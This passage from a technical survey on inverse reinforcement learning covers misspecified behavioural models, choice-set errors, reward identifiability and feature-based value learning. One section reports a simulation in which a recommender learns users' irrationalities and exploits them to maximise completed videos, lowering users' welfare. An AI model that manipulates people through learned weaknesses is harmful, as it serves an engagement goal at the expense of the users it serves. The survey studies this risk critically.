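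Human judgements still had to provide the standard. For some biases the judge tended to mistake the unbiased answer for the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse its verdicts. That is encouraging for Armstrong's hope that a few labels could give access to much more knowledge. But logic or probability can settle most of these questions. In one, people judge a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Logic and probability can't settle whether the cake eater's dinners were mistakes.

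Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrules what people say they want. They argue that their method does this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for impatience or temptation, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' expectations of people are closer to what people expect of one another than to how people actually behave. This makes the models poor substitutes for demonstrators, but possibly better sources of human judgement. Still, a model that expects people to be too rational might interpret their mistakes as preferences.

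### When a system exploits the mistakes it has learned

A system that knows where people go wrong can use that knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that bear on the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit their irrationalities. The probability that the user watches to the end is

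exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the video's distance from the user's preferences and Δ_p its distance from their weaknesses. The user's reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.70. The user has a 47% chance of finishing it, and watching it is worth 5 to them. A second video has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.10. The user has a 78% chance of finishing this one, but watching it is worth −5 to them. A service that maximises completed videos will choose the second.

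In the simulations, a service that knew everything about the user and maximised completed videos got them to finish about 77% of the time, but the user's average reward was about −2.4. A service that chose what the user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46% of the time, with an average reward of about +3. A service that initially knew only the user's preferences did less harm at first, then more as it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched.

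Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of learning biases first. They worry especially about systems still in development, which might learn how to manipulate people before they have finished learning what people value.

The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm came from combining knowledge of the user's weaknesses with the goal of getting videos watched. The same knowledge would do no damage in a service designed only to please the user. The advice is also hard to follow when values are inferred from behaviour, since that requires some account of people's mistakes. The method of Schwarzer and colleagues doesn't build an explicit account, but its training data pair behaviour with known rewards, which is what another developer would need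 to learn people's weaknesses. Keeping that knowledge out of the finished system would therefore offer little protection unless the developer also controlled access to the data.

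## How wrong the behavioural model can be before the inferred values fail

A behavioural model will be at least slightly wrong, whether its builder writes down a person's mistakes or trains a network to learn them. This error is called *misspecification*. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, confusing two similar biases often did little harm, but ignoring a bias could leave the learner worse off than if it had no data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but they also found conditions under which a small error causes only a limited error in the reward.

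### A tiny bias in exactly the wrong place

In their setting, the reward has unknown parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error in a state by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_a π_true(a | s) ln( π_true(a | s) / π_assumed(a | s) ).

This is zero if the model is exactly right, and it grows as the person does more things that the model considers unlikely.

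The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It holds for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions, and any limit on the divergence, however small. In each case, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The learner gets this demonstrator's reward parameters wrong by about half the possible range or more.

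For example, suppose a learner assumes that people set a thermostat according to a bell curve around the temperature they want, with a standard deviation of 1°C. It sees one setting, 24°C, and infers that the person wants 24°C. But suppose that people who want 16°C fit this model except that one time in 2,000 they set the dial within 0.0005°C of 24. Their probability density there is then 0.5 per degree, compared with 0.4 for someone who wants 24°C, so a learner with the correct model would infer 16°C. The divergence between the two models is only about 0.016, and a narrower interval with the same density would make it smaller still.

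The odd habit causes this failure only because it falls exactly on the recorded setting. Hong and colleagues' proof likewise raises the probability of a tiny interval around each action in the dataset, so the bias depends on which actions were recorded. A person who wants 16°C would also almost never produce this recording, and their next setting would almost certainly be near 16°C. If only a few actions were available, the construction would usually fail, because making an unlikely action the most likely one would shift a lot of probability and greatly increase the divergence.

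### When a better model gives better values

The positive theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. With one reward parameter, this means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the true and the assumed policies, and conclude that

E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × average KL.

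The average on the right covers only the states the demonstrator visits under their real reward function, so errors in other states don't count.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ that minimises the average of −ln π_assumed. Because of the curvature, moving from that θ to the true one raises the average by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. At the true θ, the difference between the average and the lowest value any model could achieve is exactly the divergence. The rise therefore can't be larger than the divergence, which proves the bound.

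In the thermostat example, c = 1. If people set the dial 0.5°C too high on average, the divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and the bound on the squared error is 0.25. The learner's error can therefore be at most 0.5°C, which equals its actual error.

The bound is less reassuring for the person who picks cake on 70% of evenings. Under noisy rationality at temperature 1, the curvature is P(cake) × P(salad). If we know that the difference in reward lies between −0.85 and 0.85, the curvature is at least c = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose the person really prefers salad by 0.65 but feels a temptation of 1.5 towards cake. A model without temptation would predict that someone with those values picks cake on 34% of evenings, so the divergence is about 0.265. The bound allows an error of √(2 × 0.265/0.21) ≈ 1.6, and the actual error is 1.5, which is large enough to make us order the wrong dish. The bound guarantees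 the right dish only if the divergence is below about 0.045.

Log-concavity fails when an action makes sense for low and high values of θ but not for those in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up could have either kind of reward, so a small error in the behavioural model could move the estimate of θ from one end of its range to the other.

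They also bound the divergence that results from assuming the wrong discount factor:

average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ_assumed − γ_true| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. A limit that high rules out very little. The formula shows that the error disappears as the two discount factors converge, but it doesn't show that a difference of 0.01 is safe.

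### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Their experiments suggest that ordinary biases do much less harm than the worst case. The first used three 8-by-4 grids with walls and lava, where each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The goal was worth 3, and a stopping place on the way was worth 1. The learner inferred the goal's value, given a range of 1 to 4, and assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In all three grids, small divergences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

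The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game where the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. The results were averages over ten datasets of 10,000 observations each.

To test this with real behaviour, they recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's behavioural model mixed this imitation with a near-optimal policy. As the imitation's share rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred reward fell. They saw no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the inferred reward badly wrong.

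This is good evidence for simple tasks, but the tests were favourable to the learner. Each reward had only one unknown number. In the human experiment, the imitation also served as the true human policy, so each change to the mixture moved the model directly towards that policy. Improvements to psychological models are less orderly, because correcting one bias could make the inferred reward less accurate if that bias had been cancelling out another.

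### The errors that noisy rationality tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask when a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the correct optimal policies. Their answers depend on the behavioural model the learner assumes.

| Assumed model | Ranks all policies correctly | Finds the correct optimal policies |
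|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Only if nothing but the temperature is wrong | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong | Under a condition with no simple description |
| Perfect optimality | Never, outside trivial cases | Only if the model is exactly right |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the cake eater's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers that cake is worth 0.85 more than salad when the true difference is 1.70, but it still correctly ranks cake above salad.

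The condition for finding the optimal policies allows many more kinds of error. Suppose someone values cake most, then salad, then soup, but chooses cake on 60% of evenings, soup on 30% and salad on 10%. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will correctly order cake, but if the cake runs out, it will wrongly order soup.

The condition has to hold whatever the person's values are. A lasting temptation violates it, because someone might prefer salad to cake only slightly, and the temptation could outweigh that preference. The cautious traveller who takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection also violates it. That traveller often avoids the faster route, which would be best for someone who never made mistakes, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality may conclude that they dislike it.

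None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the ground is slippery, so a step to the right takes a person directly right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the two people behave identically. A learner that assumes the ground is firm will infer that both like moving directly right, although the second dislikes it.

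### Small errors that reverse the ranking

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found no guarantee that an almost correct discount factor leads to an almost correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in the earlier paper that it would. They used the same distance between reward functions as in their theorems about changed environments, with 0 for identical rankings of policies and 1 for opposite ones. To calculate it, they remove any shaping and redistribution, scale both reward functions to length 1, and halve the straight-line distance between them. This distance limits how much someone could lose by optimising one reward function instead of the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

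Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. That is the distance between any informative reward function and one that ranks all policies equally. The guarantee fails because behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous even when the model is correct, and two reward functions that produce the same behaviour at the true discount factor can rank policies in opposite orders at the assumed one. The learner infers the same reward function in both cases, so the inferred function must be at least 0.5 from one of the two.

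Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change to the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, a person who prefers cake to salad by 0.01 chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers salad by 0.01 chooses cake 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

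Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their later work that this example involves rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. The mistake would also reduce the person's reward by only 0.01 per dinner. Requiring the reward function to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of that size could come from shaping, which doesn't affect decisions. Requiring a minimum difference in reward between the dishes does help. If the person prefers one dish by at least 0.5, they choose it at least 62% of the time, and an error of less than 12 percentage points can't make it look like the less popular dish.

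For noisy rationality, the 2024 paper also gives an exact condition for keeping the distance below a chosen limit. The person must act just as a noisily rational person with slightly different values would, where changes in values that leave the ranking intact don't count towards the difference. Villin and colleagues prove a related result for learning from several environments. If a nearby reward function explains the demonstrator's behaviour in all of them, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own policy.

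### Why the two sets of theorems differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measure error. The table applies both measures to the choice between cake and salad.

| True r_cake − r_salad | Inferred difference | Squared error | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| −0.65 | 0.85 | 2.25 | 1 |

The ranking distance suits a system that will act on the inferred reward, since a wrong temperature affects none of its decisions. But it gives the same penalty for reversing a preference of 0.01 as for reversing a preference of 10, so a builder also needs to know how large the reversed preferences are.

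The theorems also cover different sets of cases. Hong and colleagues fix one true reward, assume that the data identify it uniquely, and average over the datasets that the demonstrator might produce. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample disproves it, however unusual. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems the data don't identify a unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

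These two objections are connected. Shaping a reward leaves every action's probability unchanged, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. If the reward can take any value in any state, c is therefore zero, and the bound of 2/c guarantees nothing. When the only unknown is the value of a single goal, as in the grid experiments, shaping is impossible. This difference explains how Hong and colleagues can prove that a slightly wrong discount factor does limited harm while Skalse and Abate prove that it can be disastrous. A builder can make the inference more stable by describing the reward with a few parameters, as long as those parameters can represent what the person values.

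### Options the person did not have

Even a model that correctly describes how people choose can lead to the wrong inferred values if it assumes the wrong set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

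An error of this kind can make the learner infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a driver gets −1 for each hour of travel. Because of road closures, they can choose only between a three-hour route and a four-hour one, and they take the shorter. The learner doesn't know about the closures and thinks that the options were one, two and three hours. It considers two hypotheses, that the driver gets −1 per hour or +1 per hour, and applies noisy rationality with β = 1:

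- P(three hours | dislikes driving) = e⁻³ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.09
- P(three hours | likes driving) = e³ / (e¹ + e² + e³) ≈ 0.67

The trip is therefore evidence, by more than 7 to 1, that the driver enjoys long journeys. After five such trips, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. With the correct options, each trip would have favoured the truth by 2.7 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues tested errors like this on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, using randomly chosen sets of paths. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

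| Did the person have the best path? | The robot's assumed set of paths | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Included extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Included extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Did both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. The robot's inference can move directly away from the truth only in this last situation, where the person's choice may be the worst on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

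The first two losses cancel out because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the loss. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. Real biases aren't so symmetrical. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot's set had one extra path, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, and this small difference led to a loss of 0.67.

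Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large set of options. This makes the worst case less likely, but doesn't prevent mistakes like the one about the peanuts, where the set was already too large. If the learner in the driving example added the four-hour route to its list, each trip would still favour the wrong conclusion, by 2.7 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

### Checks a builder can run

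Before collecting any data, a builder can plot each action's log-probability under the assumed model against each reward parameter. The plots will reveal flat stretches and double peaks, where a small error in the model could have a large effect. The builder can then infer the reward several times, with different plausible discount factors, transition probabilities and sets of options, and compare the resulting policies. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so a recommendation that changes within that range isn't reliable. Varying the temperature is less important, since that should only rescale the reward.

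*MAVRL* (2026) shows how to test a method in simulation, where the true reward is available. The researchers gave the learner a wrong parameter for one type of feedback at a time. In separate tests, they changed the environment, for instance the gravity and wind in Lunar Lander, and trained new policies on the same inferred reward. Combining several types of feedback made up for most of the wrong parameters, so a builder who doubts one behavioural model may benefit from adding a different source of evidence.

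In real recordings, some problems show up as behaviour the model can't explain. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default policy if a person does something its model had ruled out, and suggest checking its list of options with the person. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more graded test. Its method infers one reward function for all the recordings, freezes it, and then finds the smallest adjustment to the reward in each recording that would make the person's actions look optimal. A large adjustment may mean the person was responding to something the recording left out, such as a closed road.

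However, a good fit doesn't show that the inferred values are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes a network that can't represent the person's policy from a wrong assumption about how the person makes decisions. Testing predictions on new recordings can expose an inadequate network, but a wrong assumption about decisions can still fit perfectly, as it can for the cake eater.

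A builder can check for this kind of error by testing people on tasks with known rewards, like those that Schwarzer and colleagues use for training. A model that assumes noisy rationality can find the correct optimal policies only if people choose the best option most often. If they regularly choose something worse, the builder knows which mistakes to add to the model. If they do choose the best option most often, the builder still has to assume that they choose equally well in tasks where the reward is unknown.

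## Narrowing the set of values considered possible

A builder can test a behavioural model only on tasks where the reward is known. For other tasks, the builder may want to make assumptions about the values themselves, such as that they are simple or depend on only a few things. How much such an assumption helps depends on how the learner uses it.

### Choosing among rewards that fit

Someone who always orders their favourite dish, cake, never reveals whether they prefer salad or soup. If the cake runs out, the learner could use a fixed rule to pick one of the reward functions that fit their orders, such as the simplest. With any such rule, it would choose the same dish for everyone who always orders cake, so it would be wrong about those who prefer the other one.

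Skalse and Abate prove this in general. Write f(R) for the behaviour that reward function R produces, and g(R) for what we want to know about R, such as the second-best dish. The rule I takes a behaviour x and returns a reward function that fits it, so f(I(x)) = x. Suppose the rule always leads to the right answer, whatever the true reward function is. If R₁ and R₂ both produce the behaviour x, then

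g(R₁) = g(I(x)) = g(R₂).

A rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be right every time only if those functions all agree on the answer. In that case, any other such rule would be right every time too. If every reward function might be the true one, no inductive bias for choosing among those that fit can remove the ambiguity.

A rule can still be right most of the time. If four in five cake lovers prefer salad to soup, a learner that offers them salad will please 80% of them. But it succeeds because of a fact about people's tastes, and a preference for simple rewards would work as well only if it happened to match that fact.

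Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for a learner whose behavioural model is wrong. They require the rule to work both for people the model describes correctly and for the people the learner actually observes. If R₁ fits the behaviour under the learner's model and R₂ is the person's true reward function, the rule's single answer has to be right for both, so the two must again agree. The cake eater who gives in to temptation really prefers salad, but under noisy rationality the only difference in reward that fits their behaviour favours cake, so the learner cannot choose an answer that favours salad.

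### How much a good choice can save

These two theorems treat all wrong answers alike. A good rule can do slightly more if we measure how wrong the answer is. Let D be the *diameter* of the set of rewards that fit, which is the largest distance between any two of them. If R₁ and R₂ are that far apart and the learner picks R, then

D ≤ d(R₁, R) + d(R, R₂),

so R is at least D/2 from one of them. Any reward that fits is within D of the truth, so the best choice can at most halve the worst-case error.

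That rarely matters for the standard models. Under noisy rationality, the diameter is zero as long as the environment stays the same, so there is no error to reduce. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, the diameter is usually 1, and in the worst case even the best choice of reward function does no better than one that ranks all policies equally.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the loss in whatever task the system has to perform. They recommend the option whose largest loss, over all the rewards that fit, is smallest. Suppose that two possibilities remain:

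| Possible reward function | Cake | Salad | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The learner can't be sure of serving the best dish, but if it always serves cake, it loses at most 0.1. If it serves cake ten times out of eleven and salad the rest of the time, it loses 0.09 under either possibility. For a case like this, the paper suggests serving the two equally often, but that would lose 0.5 if the first possibility were true. If cake were worth 0 under the second possibility, no plan could guarantee a loss below 0.5, and the learner would need more evidence or a stronger assumption.

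When the learner has to output a reward function instead of a plan, the safest choice may not fit the behaviour. The point halfway between the two rows is 0.95 for cake, 0.5 for salad and 0 for soup, which is neither of the two possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli note that this is counterintuitive, since researchers have concentrated on finding rewards that fit. A central choice can't always halve the error. If three possible reward functions are all a distance of 1 apart, the best choice is still about 0.58 from each.

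### Restricting both the truth and the answer

Making an assumption only about the true reward doesn't help much either. Skalse and Abate point out that their theorems about changed environments apply to every true reward, however ordinary. For each true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour now but ranks policies very differently after the change. Knowing that a driver has moderate feelings about traffic doesn't help if the learner can still conclude that the driver gets a reward of 1,000 from a clear ring road and −996 from a jam.

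It can help if the builder assumes that the true reward function belongs to some smaller set and allows the learner to return only members of that set. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can then be a problem only if both are in the set. For example, requiring that rewards not depend on the next state rules out redistribution, as described earlier. To rule out shaping, the builder could assume that the person gets a reward from only one transition, such as a commuter's step through the front door. Shaping would also change the reward for other transitions, such as staying at home, so the resulting reward function would fall outside the set.

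Such a restriction is useful only if it is true. In the earlier example, a learner that allows only one rewarded transition will infer that the student is rewarded by receiving the degree, and predict that the student will stop studying if the university closes. That prediction will be wrong if the student loves studying. A student who loves studying and one who only wants the degree may behave identically until the university closes, so the evidence for the restriction has to come from something other than their behavior before then.

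The restriction doesn't have to be true of everyone to be useful. Suppose that 90% of students have reward functions in the set, and that members of the set that produce the same behaviour always agree on what we want to know. A learner that has the correct behavioural model and picks from the set whenever it can will then be right about at least 90% of students. A preference for simple rewards, or for rewards that are zero almost everywhere, can work this way. Skalse and Abate describe this argument but leave a fuller probabilistic analysis for later.

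Restricting the possible rewards can reveal that a behavioural model is wrong, but it does less to correct the model. If we know that the cake eater doesn't prefer cake, no permitted reward can explain why they choose it 70% of the time under noisy rationality. The learner can then tell that the model is wrong, provided that the restriction is right.

### Values built from known features

Abbeel and Ng's assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, is a restriction that engineers really use. It can be as loose as they like. With a separate feature for every state and action, Abbeel and Ng note, the sum can represent any reward function, which brings the ambiguity back. A short list permits fewer rewards, but even two features can leave the answer open. Suppose that every fast road in a town also has few stop signs, so that the two features always have the same value.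 Then

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ = (w₁ + w₂)φ₁,

and the driver's behaviour depends only on the sum of the weights. A system that plans routes in a city where the fast roads have many stop signs needs to know each weight separately.

A list of features does allow a guarantee about how many demonstrations are enough to match the expert. Suppose that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds a policy whose total reward is at most ε below the expert's if the number of recordings, m, satisfies

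m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

In the proof, the learner estimates the expert's discounted total for each feature by averaging over the recordings. These totals are at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ puts them between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each scaled estimate is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²m). The probability that any of the k estimates is off by that much is at most k times this bound. Choosing τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k) keeps the length of the combined error below ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's approximations. Setting 2ke^(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

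Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found that far fewer recordings are enough when k is large. If the weights add up to 1, the error in the total reward can't be larger than the largest error in any one feature. Each estimate therefore needs an accuracy that depends on ε but not on √k, and k remains only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

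where ε′ is ε/3 if we ignore errors in computation and in the choice of features. They require the weights to be non-negative, but roughly doubling the number of features covers the same rewards and hardly changes the result. They also believe that the improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give these numbers of recordings:

| Features | Discount factor | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
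|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 0.99 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 21 billion | 191 million |

Both guarantees weaken if the list is incomplete. If the best weighted sum differs from the true reward by up to 0.01 in some states, Syed and Schapire's bound on the shortfall grows by 2 × 0.01/(1 − γ), regardless of the number of recordings. At γ = 0.99, the increase is 2, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

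### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire require weights to be non-negative, which assumes that the builder knows which features are good. A system can use this knowledge to improve on the expert. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights.

For example, suppose a driver's usual route scores 4 for speed and 4 for quiet, and another route scores 5 and 6. If the weights on speed and quiet are non-negative and add up to 1, the second route is better by at least 1. The system can then treat the usual route as a mistake without modelling why the driver takes it, so in this case an assumption about values replaces one about behaviour. This works only when one option is better under every permitted weighting. It also fails if the builder gets the sign of a weight wrong. If the driver finds quiet streets dull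 and the weights are really 0.5 for speed and −0.5 for quiet, the second route is worse by 0.5.

### Must human values have few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) uses Abbeel and Ng's formula to argue that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution limited human motivation to a small number of channels. It treats the formula's k as the number of dimensions of human values and the result as the number of demonstrations a learner needs. It concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations. With 10 dimensions instead of 1,000, the number of demonstrations needed falls by a factor of about 200. The essay expresses confidence in the direction of this argument but not in the numbers.

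The formula can't support the argument, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be more than necessary. Proving that 21 billion are enough doesn't show that 20,000 are too few. That would take a lower bound above 20,000, meaning a proof that every possible learner fails with fewer demonstrations than that bound. Syed and Schapire's formula already lowers the sufficient number from 21 billion to 191 million for the same ε.

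ε is an absolute amount of reward, but the essay also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance of regret. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. If we allow a shortfall of 10% of the maximum, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 12,000 recordings for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000. Syed and Schapire's gives about 11,000 and 19,000, so a hundredfold increase in features less than doubles the number of recordings.

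In practice, far fewer recordings have been enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a large grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For ε = 0.1, their formula gives about a billion recordings, but the algorithm approached the expert's performance with a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, it imitated each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration. The inferred weights also looked sensible. Collisions got a weight of −0.08 for a driver who avoided other cars and +0.23 for one who tried to hit them.

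However, all these figures measure how well the learner performs the task, not whether it recovers the true reward. The formula could be far too optimistic for learning what someone values. In the town where fast roads always have few stop signs, for example, no number of recordings would separate the two weights.

The essay's critics raised a different problem: having few dimensions doesn't make values simple. A comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cited evidence that a few directions inside a language model control whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another commenter answered that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The number means something only to a system that already has the concept. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng's k is the number of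 weights still to be learned once someone has supplied the features. Ten features such as "fairness" might each take an enormous amount of information to describe.

The same critic doubted that the evolutionary bottleneck explains much. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are simple, a person's values also depend on a lifetime of complex experience.

The essay proposes a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of how people compare pairs of options should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. This result would show only that ten dimensions are enough for the questions people were asked. A system might need more dimensions in situations no one has faced, and the predictions could be accurate partly because people's mistakes are predictable too.

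### Inferring some values from others

People care about many things that they never get a chance to demonstrate. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not having a scorpion in one's bedroom. We can be confident that a stranger wants this too, because a scorpion would threaten their health. De Font-Reaulx argues that most of our values have this rational structure, in which we value one thing for its expected effect on other things we value. A learner could then infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

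The proposal represents a person's beliefs about causes as a network, with arrows from each outcome to the outcomes it affects. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summing over the outcomes x that it affects.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact on x simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own, and they describe what would happen if someone brought o about. This matters because frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccinated people might catch flu more often than others even though the vaccine works. The sum should include only direct effects. Otherwise it would count a week of missed work twice, once as part of the value of having flu and once by itself.

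Suppose that Miriam, the person in de Font-Reaulx's example, values having flu at −100 and a sore arm at −1, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth

−1 + (−100) × (0.04 − 0.10) = 5,

so she should want the vaccine. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact is zero, the vaccine is worth −1, and she should decline it. A learner that knows how she feels about flu and sore arms can predict both choices without having seen either.

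In this model, the value of any outcome is a weighted sum of the things a person values for their own sake, with weights that depend on their beliefs about causes. If there are only a few such things, the network supplies the features assumed in the bottleneck argument. However, the formula allows every outcome to have its own intrinsic value, so it narrows the possible values only if we also assume which outcomes can matter for their own sake.

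That assumption matters when the learner infers values from behaviour. If being vaccinated is worth 5 to Miriam, she may dislike flu, as described, or she may be indifferent to flu and enjoy vaccination itself. De Font-Reaulx worries that inverse reinforcement learning would naturally lead to the second conclusion, because a utility function records how much someone values an outcome but not why. The standard formalism can represent both explanations, since it distinguishes an action's immediate reward from Q\*, which includes later consequences, but it provides no basis for choosing between them. Watching what Miriam does after she becomes immune would help, just as watching the student after the university closes would.

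The learner also has to know what Miriam believes. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by only one percentage point, the same behaviour implies that flu is worth −600 to her. Skalse and Abate showed that even small errors in the transition probabilities can rule out any guarantee about the inferred reward. Here the learner would have to correctly estimate the probabilities that Miriam believes.

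De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation as calculations of expected value. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests instead that values are mostly concepts learned through language and linked to feelings by webs of association. It describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. If it is right about how values work, Miriam might want the vaccine because she associates it with being a responsible person, and might still want it after learning that it can't help her.

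Predictions about extreme cases should be more reliable. De Font-Reaulx expects that a system with a good model of human motives could easily predict that people would not want an unprecedented catastrophe, since it would destroy most of what they care about. That seems right, because nearly all of a person's basic values count against a catastrophe, so the exact strength of each value hardly matters. It matters more when values conflict, as when a treatment prolongs someone's life but makes it more painful.

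De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that depend on false beliefs. Suppose that a smoker values smoking itself at 5 and serious illness at −1,000, and believes that smoking is harmless. Given that belief, smoking is worth 5 to them. If smoking raises their risk of illness by ten percentage points, the same formula with accurate probabilities gives 5 − 1,000 × 0.10 = −95. A system that has learned everything about this person's values and beliefs still needs a normative assumption to decide which of the two numbers to act on.

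## Taking the assumptions from human-like representations and pretrained models

Engineers often give a learner the concepts that a short list of features relies on by starting from a *pretrained model*, a neural network that has learned to predict large amounts of text or pictures before it is trained on any demonstrations. The network turns each situation into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and tends to respond similarly to situations with similar representations. If situations that people consider similar also have similar representations, a few examples of a person's values should be enough to predict many others.

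### From similar actions to similar ratings

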